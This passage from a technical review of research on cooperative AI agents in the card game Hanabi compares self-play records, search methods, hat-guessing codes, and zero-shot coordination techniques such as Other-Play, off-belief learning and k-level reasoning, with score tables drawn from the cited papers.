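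Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They trained agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agents had an LSTM memory but used neither BAD's update nor SAD's extra input, and they did not search during play. In self-play they scored 24.51, 24.76, 24.59 and 24.09 with two, three, four and five players, though the same agents did badly with partners from other training runs. Each score is an average over four or five runs, so the results don't depend on picking a lucky one. PPO explores by drawing actions from the policy, so actions that the agent rates as poor become rare as it learns. That may keep signals readable without special measures.

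Learning agents can therefore develop effective conventions without calculating what each move implies, but it is harder to tell which part of a training method is responsible. In *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) let two players see their own cards, which removes the need for informative hints. Their PPO agents averaged only 20.66, while a simpler policy-gradient method reached 23.72. Both scores are well below those of Forkel and colleagues' agents, which could not see their own cards, so ordinary differences in training can matter more than how an agent handles beliefs.

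### Search during play

A search program simulates what might follow from each available move before choosing one. Lerer and colleagues applied search to Hanabi with a method called SPARTA. It starts from a blueprint, a learned or hand-written policy that all the players have agreed on.

In the single-agent version, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. The searching player keeps a list of the hands it might hold and filters it after each of its partner's moves, as in BAD. This belief is exact because the program stores the whole list. On its own turn, the player samples hands from the list, tries each legal action on them, and simulates the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint. It takes the action with the highest average score if that score beats the blueprint action's by more than 0.05 points.

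Two players cannot simply search at the same time, because each would wrongly assume that the other was following the blueprint. When Lerer and colleagues let both players search independently, with the hand-written program SmartBot as the blueprint, the average score fell from 22.99 to about 14 in the worst settings. With a large threshold for leaving the blueprint, the average rose to 24.18, slightly below the 24.21 that a single searching player achieved.

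In the multi-agent version, each player repeats its teammate's search for every hand the teammate might have seen, using the same random seed, to find which hands would have led to the observed move. At the start of a two-player game this could require almost ten million searches, so the players wait to do this until hints have reduced the number of possible hands. A game still took about 90 hours of processor time, compared with two hours for single-agent search.

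Search raised the best two-player SAD agent's score from 24.08 to 24.53 with one player searching and to 24.61 with both. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1 to 75.5 per cent. Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics on human play, but experienced players told them that the best human pairs might play 60 to 70 per cent of games perfectly. With one player searching, even SmartBot, which uses simple hand-written conventions, outscored SAD without search, so such a program could gain more from search than SAD had gained from learning better conventions.

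Lerer and colleagues also prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than

2TΔ|A| / √N

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per turn. The bound shrinks as N grows, but it is far too loose to be of practical use here. Grooten and colleagues prove that a game can last 89 turns. With 20 actions, a 25-point range and 10,000 simulations, the formula allows a loss of 890 points. The case for search in Hanabi therefore rests on the measured scores.

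Later work made search more flexible. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a program that retrains its policy network for the current position during the game. The program scored 24.62 with two players. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces the exact list of possible hands with a network that generates plausible ones.

### Hat-guessing codes

The hand-written hat codes remain the strongest approach for larger teams, because a single hint can instruct everyone at once. With five players there are always eight kinds of hint, since the player can name a colour or a rank to any of four teammates. Suppose the team numbers both the hints and the possible instructions from 0 to 7, and the right instructions for the four listeners are 3, 6, 1 and 5. Their sum, 15, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so the player gives hint 7. The listener who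 should receive instruction 6 can see the other three listeners' hands, so she adds 3, 1 and 5 to get 9, which leaves a remainder of 1, and subtracts that from 7 to get 6.

Hat codes lose their advantage with two players, because there is only one listener and fewer kinds of hint. WTFWThat averages 19.45 with two players, but 24.20, 24.83 and 24.89 with three, four and five. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) mentions an earlier program that combined hat codes with search, but it took about ten seconds per move, and the competition allowed 40 milliseconds. In 2019, Lerer and colleagues added single-agent search to WTFWThat, which raised its averages to 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94 with three, four and five players.

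Lerer and colleagues consider such codes somewhat against the spirit of the game because they ignore the literal content of hints. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD fell short of these codes because it does not deliberately explore different conventions.

### The self-play record in 2026

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the best published scores for learned agents. Its design, Ataraxos, was originally for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. It combines a policy trained in self-play with a second network that generates possible hands. On each turn in Hanabi, the player runs 10,000 simulations and uses the results to adjust its policy once more for that decision. All the players can search this way without reproducing each other's calculations, probably because the adjusted policy stays close enough to the trained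 one for teammates to interpret the moves correctly. For each team size, the Hanabi networks took only three days to train on a single graphics processor.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTFWThat with search (2019) | 22.78 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |
| SAD or VDN with search (2019) | 24.61 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| PPO without search (2025) | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 |
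| Ataraxos (2025) | 24.65 | 24.86 | 24.85 | 24.41 |

Sokota and colleagues report a statistically significant new record at every team size, but they compare Ataraxos only with other learned agents. WTFWThat with search still scores higher with four and five players. The two-player improvement over the 24.62 from 2021 is also less certain than it sounds, because Grooten and colleagues list that older score with a standard error of 0.03, about as large as the gain. Small gaps between papers may also reflect different scoring rules, since switching between strict and lenient scoring changed BAD's average by 0.26 points, more than the difference between many of the entries above.

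No team can score 25 on every deal. If all the 1s are at the bottom of the deck, for example, the players run out of turns. Nobody knows the highest possible average. With four players, WTFWThat with search gets a perfect score in 96.4 per cent of games, which leaves little room for improvement. With two players, Ataraxos gets a perfect score in 77.5 per cent of games, and it is unclear on how many of the remaining deals any pair could have scored 25.

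There is therefore little left to learn from self-play Hanabi about whether agents can coordinate with partners they trained with. The clearest remaining gap is in the five-player game, where Ataraxos gets a perfect score 58 per cent of the time and WTFWThat, a hand-written program, does so 95.5 per cent of the time with search. No learning agent has yet matched the hand-written program in that game.

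## Why do agents that score well together fail with unfamiliar partners?

A high self-play score is poor evidence of how well an agent will play with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) average 23.97 points in two-player Hanabi with their own partners. When Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired SAD agents from separate training runs in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the average fell to 2.52. The agents had learned the same game by the same method, but they used conventions that their new partners did not share.

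### Cross-play as a test

In cross-play, researchers pair one player from each of two separately trained teams and average the scores over both seating orders. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and had every pairing play 10,000 games.

In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) tested the same SAD agents and found that mismatched teams lost their third life in 87.2 per cent of games, which counts as 0 under strict scoring. The teams' average score of 2.52 therefore implies an average of nearly 20 points in the games they survived, though a few compatible pairs may account for many of those games.

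Hu and colleagues looked for the cause by recording how often each move followed each hint. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". A team that makes this kind of mistake three times usually loses the game.

They call the wider problem zero-shot coordination and pose it as a question for designers. Suppose several firms build self-driving cars that will have to deal with each other in new traffic situations. The firms can agree on a general learning method but not on what the cars will learn. Which method should they choose? In the ad-hoc team play that Bard and colleagues proposed, a partner might play in any style, but the agent first sees some of the partner's games. In zero-shot coordination, the agent sees nothing beforehand, but its designer can assume that the partner's designer was also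 preparing for unfamiliar partners.

Cross-play between runs of one method is an easy substitute for testing with real strangers. Hu and colleagues treat a good cross-play result as necessary for playing well with people, but they don't claim it is sufficient.

### The lever game

A lever game shows why self-play leads to this failure. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. If the levers all look alike, the players can only choose at random, so they score 0.1 on average.

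If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, players who choose at random among the nine better levers match one time in nine and average 0.11. Players who both choose the worse lever score 0.9 every time. Self-play never leads to that choice, because an agent that can practise with its partner does better by settling on any one of the nine. In 30 training runs, self-play agents learned to score 1 with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs.

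People often solve such puzzles with outside knowledge. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both think of the same landmark. Zero-shot coordination rules out this kind of help, since each designer may have numbered the levers differently.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained to do its best with ordinary self-play agents would choose at random among the nine better levers, because none of those partners would ever choose the 0.9 lever.

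### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues turned the lesson of the lever game into a training method called Other-Play. It relies on the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If φ is such a relabelling, then

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

for every state s, action a and next state s′, and similar equations hold for rewards and observations. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine better levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, so is any reshuffling of the five colours, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing. Reshuffling the ranks doesn't work, because stacks must run from 1 to 5.

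A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If φ swaps red and blue, a policy in which "red" means "play your newest card" becomes one in which "blue" means that. The two policies score the same in self-play, so a training run produces one or the other by chance.

Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises a different quantity:

J_OP(π) = E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

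Here E is the average over all symmetries φ, each equally likely. In the lever game, an agent that picks one of the nine better levers is paired with a partner whose choice the symmetry moves at random among those nine, so it averages 0.11. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so no symmetry moves it. In Hanabi, the convention that "red" means "play your newest card" works only under the 24 colour relabellings that leave red in place.

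The training program shuffles the colours separately for each agent at the start of every game. A green card might look red to one player and white to the other. The program translates the cards, stacks, discards and hints consistently for each player, so a hint still conveys its grounded information. But a player that says "red" cannot know which colour its partner will hear, so the two cannot attach a special meaning to the word.

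### Why it should be the best rule, and what that assumes

Hu and colleagues argue that designers who cannot confer have no better option than Other-Play. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves the game unchanged, so relabelling one player at random gives the same expected score as relabelling both at random and independently. Designers who share no labels face the second case, because any learning method they both use is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy. Other-Play finds the policy that does best under those conditions, so no other shared method has a higher expected score. It is also an equilibrium between learning methods rather than between moves, because if one designer uses it, the other cannot gain by using something else.

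The argument assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries, share no labels, and both use Other-Play, and that training finds the best policy. Treutlein and colleagues found that the original proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the objective has only one best solution.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses two small games to show when this assumption holds. In one, two players each choose one of three levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again, scoring a point for each match. They have to guess in the first round. If they match, both repeat their choice, and if they don't, both move to the lever that neither chose. They always match in the second round, so they average 1⅓ points.

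With only two levers, the plan for the second round is no longer unique. After a match, both players could repeat their choice or both could switch. Either plan works only if both players follow it. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play rates the plans equally, and separate training runs may end up with different ones.

Treutlein and colleagues repair the method by adding a rule for breaking such ties, and they prove that the repaired version is optimal for designers without shared labels. They then conclude that this version of the problem doesn't capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination, which researchers intended to avoid arbitrary choices between equally good conventions. Their objection is sound, because designers who can agree on a tie-breaking rule beforehand have come close to agreeing on the convention itself. Treutlein and colleagues suggest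 letting designers share only high-level ideas, with no common code, parameters or random seeds, but they do not formally define this version.

### What Other-Play achieved in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, with and without the auxiliary task of predicting the status of the agent's own cards. The third column leaves out the agent that did worst with the others in its group.

| Method | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent | Self-play |
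|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD with both | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play average by almost 13 points while barely lowering the self-play score. The auxiliary task raised the average by 15, even though it uses no knowledge of symmetry and Hu and Foerster had introduced it for self-play. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on grounded information and on predictions they can make confidently. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task raised the average by another 4.4 points, but by only 1.4 when the worst agents were excluded. For SAD, then, dealing with colour symmetry was only one way to make agents compatible, and the auxiliary task was more effective.

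The results also depended on the network's design. With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while agents with more complex networks developed different strategies and scored lower.

Some of the surviving strategies were as arbitrary as before. The agent that did worst with the best Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so shuffling them does not discourage it. "Play your fourth card" would have worked equally well, so the choice is arbitrary in the same way as the choice between repeating and switching. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than a failure of training, may explain why Other-Play agents still score about eight points less in cross-play than in self-play.

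Agents can also get a good cross-play score by avoiding the hints they would disagree about. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, and each agent practised with all the others in its population. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, but so seldom that the difference did little harm. Hu and colleagues found these agents hard for a person to play with.

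### How much the scores depend on the test

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later found almost the opposite effect in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*. They trained ten agents with each method, varying only the random seed. Their SAD agents averaged 14.12 in cross-play, and adding Other-Play lowered this to 11.35. It also lowered the averages for two other methods, from 13.55 to 11.93 and from 7.70 to 6.11, though either of these two drops could be due to chance. Using a single network design probably made the plain SAD agents more alike, which would explain their higher score but not why Other-Play lowered scores. All the agents had the same fixed amount of training, which may have been too little for Other-Play.

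Cross-play scores therefore depend on the particular agents tested as much as on the method used to train them. Their margins of error can also be misleading, because pairings that share an agent are not independent. Forkel and colleagues propose a corrected way to calculate these margins.

Yu and colleagues also paired agents with partners trained by other methods. SAD agents averaged 11.32 with these partners, while SAD agents trained with Other-Play averaged 9.25. This is consistent with the theory, under which Other-Play is guaranteed to help only if the partner uses it too.

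They then measured how often a new partner would have made the same move as the partner an agent trained with, across 900 pairings of 30 agents. Within each of the three methods they tested, this similarity correlated with the score at between 0.87 and 0.91. A method can thus do well in cross-play because all its training runs lead to much the same policy, even if an outsider could not understand it.

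Their remedy was to make the partner less predictable by replacing 20 per cent of its moves with random alternatives in the last fifth of training. SAD's average score rose from 11.32 to 13.19 with partners trained by other methods, but only from 14.12 to 14.70 with other SAD agents.

### Building symmetry into the network

Other-Play shows an agent many shuffled games and leaves it to learn that colours are interchangeable. Muglich and colleagues built this fact into the network itself in 2022. Their networks are equivariant, meaning that if someone relabels the colours in a position, the network's response changes in the same way and in no other. They achieve this by averaging:

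F(a, τ) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(g(a), g(τ))

Here f is the original network's output for action a after history τ, and the sum runs over a set G of relabellings. The program runs the network on each relabelled version of the game so far, translates the outputs back, and averages them. It also averages the memory that the network carries from turn to turn. The result is exactly equivariant if combining any two relabellings in G gives a relabelling that is also in G.

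Using all 120 relabellings would have required too much computation, so Muglich and colleagues used sets of five and ten. Agents trained and tested this way averaged 15.45 in cross-play with five relabellings and 16.08 with ten, compared with 15.32 for Other-Play with all 120. These differences are within the margin of error, but teams using ten relabellings lost their third life in 19.7 per cent of games, while Other-Play teams did so in 30.8 per cent.

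The averaging also works on agents that are already trained. With ten relabellings, it raised cross-play scores from 2.52 to 3.61 for SAD, from 10.53 to 13.62 for independent Q-learning, and from 15.32 to 16.48 for Other-Play. Other-Play's gain means that its agents had not fully learned that colours are interchangeable. SAD's gain may be small because its agents respond very differently to each relabelling, which would make the average of their responses close to random play.

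### Learning the symmetries

Equivariant networks still need someone to supply the symmetries. Muglich and colleagues removed this requirement in 2025 by looking for relabellings that preserve good play, even if they do not preserve the game's rules. These relabellings, called expected return symmetries, turn any policy with the best self-play score into another policy with the same score. Every true symmetry of the game does this, but so do some other relabellings, which can link strategies that differ in more than the names of colours.

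In Hanabi, each designer's program finds its own set in four steps:

1. It trains six self-play policies from different random seeds.
2. It chooses two actions to swap, then trains a network to translate observations so that the six policies still score well after the swap.
3. It repeats this for 64 randomly chosen swaps and keeps the 11 translations that best preserve the score.
4. It trains new agents with Other-Play, using these 11 relabellings in place of the 120 colour shuffles.

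All the agents here were trained with PPO as the base method. Plain PPO agents averaged 24.04 in self-play but only 4.02 in cross-play. The cross-play average was 8.61 for agents trained with the 120 colour shuffles and 21.64 for those trained with learned relabellings, while their self-play scores were only slightly lower, at 23.81 and 23.74. Each group had only five agents, so these averages come from few pairings, but the advantage of the learned relabellings is very large.

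The same experiment supports Treutlein and colleagues' explanation of the gap that Other-Play leaves. When Muglich and colleagues averaged the ordinary Other-Play agents over colour relabellings before testing them, the median cross-play score rose only slightly, from 8.14 to 8.70, so most of the remaining disagreement must have been about something other than colour.

Results were much weaker in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game in which players act at the same time. Learned relabellings raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents became much worse with their own partners. The method considers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, so it can't solve the game with two levers. It also depends heavily on the policies it starts from.

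### Compatibility without any symmetries

Among these methods, the best cross-play results on two-player Hanabi come from changing one setting of standard PPO. The setting is the entropy coefficient, which many training methods use to scale a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random. Forkel and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 with five players. After training, the agents always took the action to which they assigned the highest probability.

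| Players | Self-play, low coefficient | Cross-play, low coefficient | Self-play, high coefficient | Cross-play, high coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

Another small game shows why randomness helps. Two players each choose one of three actions. They score 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third, they score 1. Self-play agents settle on the first or the second action, and average 0 with unfamiliar partners. But if the bonus keeps a partner equally likely to choose the first or the second, the gains from matching and the losses from mismatching cancel out,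 so the third action is the best reply. With a coefficient of 1.2 or more, the third action was the most probable at the end of every training run.

Forkel and colleagues prove that, in every cooperative game of this type, training with a high enough coefficient always leads to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes that the agent stores a separate entry for every possible history and that training follows the exact gradient. They withdrew a stronger claim about ordinary, noisy training after finding an error in its proof.

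The required level may also be too high to be useful. Sometimes the best symmetric strategy has a player give up some reward for information that its partner must then use correctly. If training makes the partner too random to do so reliably, the player learns not to give up the reward. In Yokai, another cooperative game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

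## Can agents build conventions from the literal meaning of hints?

Other-Play stops agents from treating one colour differently from another, but it still permits arbitrary codes such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card". Off-belief learning removes such codes by training agents to read a partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) used this method to measure how well a team can play on grounded information alone, then repeated the training so that agents built conventions in steps from the literal meaning of hints. When paired in two-player Hanabi, agents from separate runs averaged 20.85 points after the first step and 23.76 after the fourth.

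### Separating the past from the future

A Hanabi player infers its own cards partly from its partner's earlier moves, so it has to assume how the partner chose them. It also has to assume how the partner will respond to its next move in order to judge what that move is worth. In self-play, both assumptions come from the policy being learned, which is how arbitrary codes arise. Suppose a speaker happens to say "red" slightly more often when the listener's newest card is playable. The listener starts to play that card on hearing "red", the speaker gets more reward for saying it in those cases, and the habit becomes a code.

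Off-belief learning uses a fixed policy, π₀, for the past and the policy being learned, π₁, for the future. A player with history τⁱ values its position as

V(τⁱ) = Σ B₀(τ | τⁱ) · V₁(τ)

The sum runs over every full history τ of the game that fits what the player has seen. B₀ is the probability of that history if everyone has followed π₀ so far, and V₁ is the expected reward from then on if everyone follows π₁.

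If π₀ acts at random, the code above cannot develop. The listener's belief comes from π₀, so it doesn't reflect the speaker's habit of saying "red" when the newest card is playable, however reliable that habit is. Playing the card looks no better than before, so the listener doesn't play it and the speaker gains nothing. The Bayesian action decoder instead updates beliefs using the speaker's current policy, so that listeners can understand new signals at once.

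Agents still learn to give useful hints, because they expect the partner to act sensibly on literal facts. If a hint gives the partner enough information to prove that a card is playable, the partner will play it. Hu and colleagues call the best policy of this kind an optimal grounded policy. They warn that giving an ordinary learner the grounded belief as an input would not have the same effect, because agents would still form conventions. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, for example, receive a card-counting belief and still develop incompatible codes.

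### A small game with two ways to communicate

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point.

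In off-belief learning, Bob treats Alice's use of the bulb as random, so he still gives each animal a probability of one half. A guess would earn him 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice therefore removes the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 because Bob can then see the animal and guess correctly. All ten training runs reached this solution and scored 5 when paired with each other. Self-play agents used the bulb and scored 10 with their own partners, but in cross-play they scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest.

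The game also shows how off-belief learning differs from k-level reasoning, an older game-theory idea in which each level learns the best response to the level below. A level-one Alice expects Bob to act at random in the future too. Showing him the pet would therefore waste 5 points, so she ends the game for 1 point.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem covers turn-based games with a maximum length. Agents must choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature T is a positive number that controls how random the choice is. Under these conditions, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, whatever the random seed.

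The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the rules and on the belief from π₀, so the policy for that turn is fixed. With the last turn fixed, the same reasoning fixes the policy for the second-to-last turn, and so on back to the first. The argument fails for ordinary self-play because there the belief on the last turn depends on how the players chose their earlier moves.

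A second theorem states that if π₀ ignores private information, this unique policy π₁ becomes an optimal grounded policy as T approaches zero. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) point out in *The Convention Gap* that a Hanabi player who picks legal moves at random does not quite meet this condition. A hint must match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand. A hand with two colours and two ranks allows four hints, while one with five of each allows ten. A random player is therefore more likely to give any particular legal hint to the first hand, so the hint weakly suggests a less varied hand. In simulations by Fukushima and colleagues, this small leak of information changed the failure rate of played cards by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points.

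Hu and colleagues also prove that the new policy's self-play score is at most t_max · T/e lower than that of π₀, where t_max is the maximum number of turns and e is about 2.718. If repeating the method eventually stops changing the policy, that policy is an equilibrium to within the same margin.

A unique policy makes agents compatible, but it may not be the best one for playing with strangers. When players move at the same time, the method no longer guarantees a unique policy, because a game with a single simultaneous move has no past to reinterpret and the method reduces to self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player. In the lever game, two players score only if they choose the same lever, and nine levers score 1 while the tenth scores 0.9. The second player would assume that the first had chosen at random, so each of the nine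 levers would be worth 0.1 to it and the tenth only 0.09. At a very low temperature, both players would choose at random among the nine and average about 0.11, whereas Other-Play agents score 0.9.

### From a literal hint to a convention

Suppose the red stack is at 1 and a player receives the hint "red", which applies only to their newest card. The player can't see nine of the red cards: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. A partner who hints at random would be about equally likely to give this hint whichever of the nine the card was. Ignoring the rest of the hand, the player concludes that the card is red and has a 2/9 (22 per cent) chance of being a playable 2.

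A second round of training replaces the random π₀ with the level-one policy, and the listener now asks why a level-one player would have said "red". Such a player expects its partner to take hints literally, so it spends tokens on facts that will help the partner play useful cards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives this hint 80 per cent of the time when the card is a red 2 and 5 per cent of the time when it is any other red card. The probability that the card is playable becomes

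(2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.05) = 82 per cent

A level-one listener would usually wait for a second hint giving the rank, while a level-two listener may play the card at once. A level-two speaker can therefore skip the second hint and save a token. The hint "red" then conveys more than its grounded information, but the extra meaning follows from reasoning that is the same in every training run.

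The order of hints can also acquire meaning. Hu and colleagues found that level-one agents sometimes name a card's colour first and sometimes its rank, depending on which is more likely to let the partner know it can play a card. The next level learns to treat this choice as evidence about the card, and higher levels build on it. Agents can also learn from what a partner avoids, because a partner that passes up a move that looks good has probably seen a reason not to make it.

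### Training on imagined hands

A program could apply the method directly by playing π₀ up to some turn and π₁ afterwards, but random players rarely reach the positions that good players do. Hu and colleagues instead train a belief model, a neural network that predicts a player's hidden hand from what the player has seen. The procedure for each level is as follows:

1. The belief model learns from games played with π₀. It predicts the hand card by card, from oldest to newest, so that each guess takes account of the earlier ones.
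2. A player chooses an action in a training game. The program draws a possible hand from the belief model and applies the same action to an imagined game in which the player holds that hand.
3. The partner responds in the imagined game, using the current version of π₁.
4. The program moves its estimate of the action's value towards the rewards from these two moves plus the estimated value of the player's next turn in the imagined game.

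The program then continues the real game to reach the next position. For the next level, it uses the policy just learned as π₀ and trains a new belief model on that policy's games.

Errors in the belief model can reintroduce arbitrary codes. In the pet game, a level-one Alice hardly ever lights the bulb. Suppose training happens to leave her doing so 0.2 per cent of the time with a dog and 0.1 per cent with a cat. A level-two Bob who sees the light then gives "dog" a probability of two thirds. Guessing "dog" earns him about 3.3 points on average, so he does, and Alice's best policy is then to light the bulb for dogs. Another run could settle on cats. Hu and colleagues did find that higher levels diverged between runs in this game, which they attribute to noise in rarely visited positions. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this source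 of error by applying off-belief learning with exact beliefs, which are practical only in small games.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained each level five times, tested the agents under strict scoring, and also paired them with three unfamiliar partners. One partner, Clone Bot, imitates human moves from 240,954 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena and scores 21.01 on average when paired with itself. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that mostly signals playable cards by naming their rank, while Color Bot mostly signals them by naming their colour.

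| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

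Ordinary self-play agents trained with the same code averaged 24.27. Agents that infer nothing from a partner's choices therefore score about 3.3 points lower, while agents that give up only secret codes score less than 0.2 points lower by level four. The level-one score also estimates how well a team can do using only the literal meaning of hints, though a neural network may fall short of the true optimum.

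The second level brought most of the improvement with Clone Bot. Later levels improved further with Color Bot but did worse with Rank Bot, so they seem to have moved towards conventions that suit some partners better than others. With three players, the level-four agents averaged 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. They scored 13.88 with Clone Bot, no better than the 14.09 at level two.

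The level-one agents' play was mostly grounded, as the theory predicts. They knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. For about another 28 per cent they knew only the rank, but Hu and colleagues found on inspection that these cards were safe whatever their colour. The agents used up hint tokens quickly, and late in the game they sometimes risked a life by playing a card they knew nothing about, but they stopped doing this when they had one life left.

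Fukushima and colleagues tested the released agents more precisely. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the cards in view and the literal content of the hints. They compared the average of these probabilities with the actual failure rate. The two should match if a partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The comparison includes a fifth level that Hu and colleagues released but did not report on.

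| Level | Failure rate expected from literal information | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier by the literal meaning of the hints, yet they lose fewer lives. The small gap at level one does not necessarily mean that the listener uses conventions. A speaker who hints at useful cards makes them safer to play than the literal calculation suggests, even if the listener doesn't realise it. Fukushima and colleagues tested only one agent per level in self-play, so their figures do not show how much results vary between training runs.

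### Why k-level training first failed and later worked

K-level reasoning also starts from a random player and adds one step of reasoning at a time. Hu and colleagues tried it in 2020 while developing Other-Play. They trained ten levels, one after another. Level nine had the best cross-play average, 6.87, but scores rose and fell from one level to the next, and level ten reached only 2.05. A related method, in which each level learns to play with a mixture of all the lower ones, scored at most 2.48 over five levels.

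In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) instead trained five levels at the same time, regularly giving each level the latest version of the level below as its partner. The table compares their level-five agents under the two training schedules.

| Schedule | Self-play | Cross-play | With its own level 4 | With level 4 from other runs | With Clone Bot |
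|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 16.97 | 17.17 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 13.03 |
| All levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 23.47 | 23.16 | 15.86 |

An agent that trains with a partner whose training is finished can learn that partner's accidental habits, so scores fell from 22.77 to 17.04 when the level-four partner came from another run. These mismatched teams lost all their lives in about 20 per cent of games, compared with 0.4 per cent for the original pairs, though the rate for mismatched teams varied greatly between runs. In over 90 per cent of the mismatched teams' losses, the agent rated the fatal play as good and its safe alternatives as bad, which suggests that it had reached positions unlike those it trained on.

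When all levels train together, each partner starts out nearly random and keeps changing. Its hints are a less reliable guide to its private information, so the agent has to rely more on what they literally reveal. Cui and colleagues checked this with belief models, which predict hidden cards from the partner's moves. The models' cross-entropy error was 1.58 for a finished level-one partner and 1.70 for a mixture of versions saved during its training.

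The new schedule explains only part of the improvement since 2020. Levels trained one after another still scored 17.17 in cross-play, far above the earlier 6.87. Differences in the networks and training programs probably account for much of that gain, but Cui and colleagues did not test them separately.

They also trained a final agent to play well with the whole hierarchy, mostly with its top two levels. It averaged 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with Clone Bot. They call 16.59 a record and list level-four off-belief agents at 16.00, but the off-belief paper reports 16.76 for those agents, so it is unclear which method does better with Clone Bot. K-level training has the practical advantage of needing no belief model and no simulator that can place players in imagined positions.

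### What the method assumes about partners

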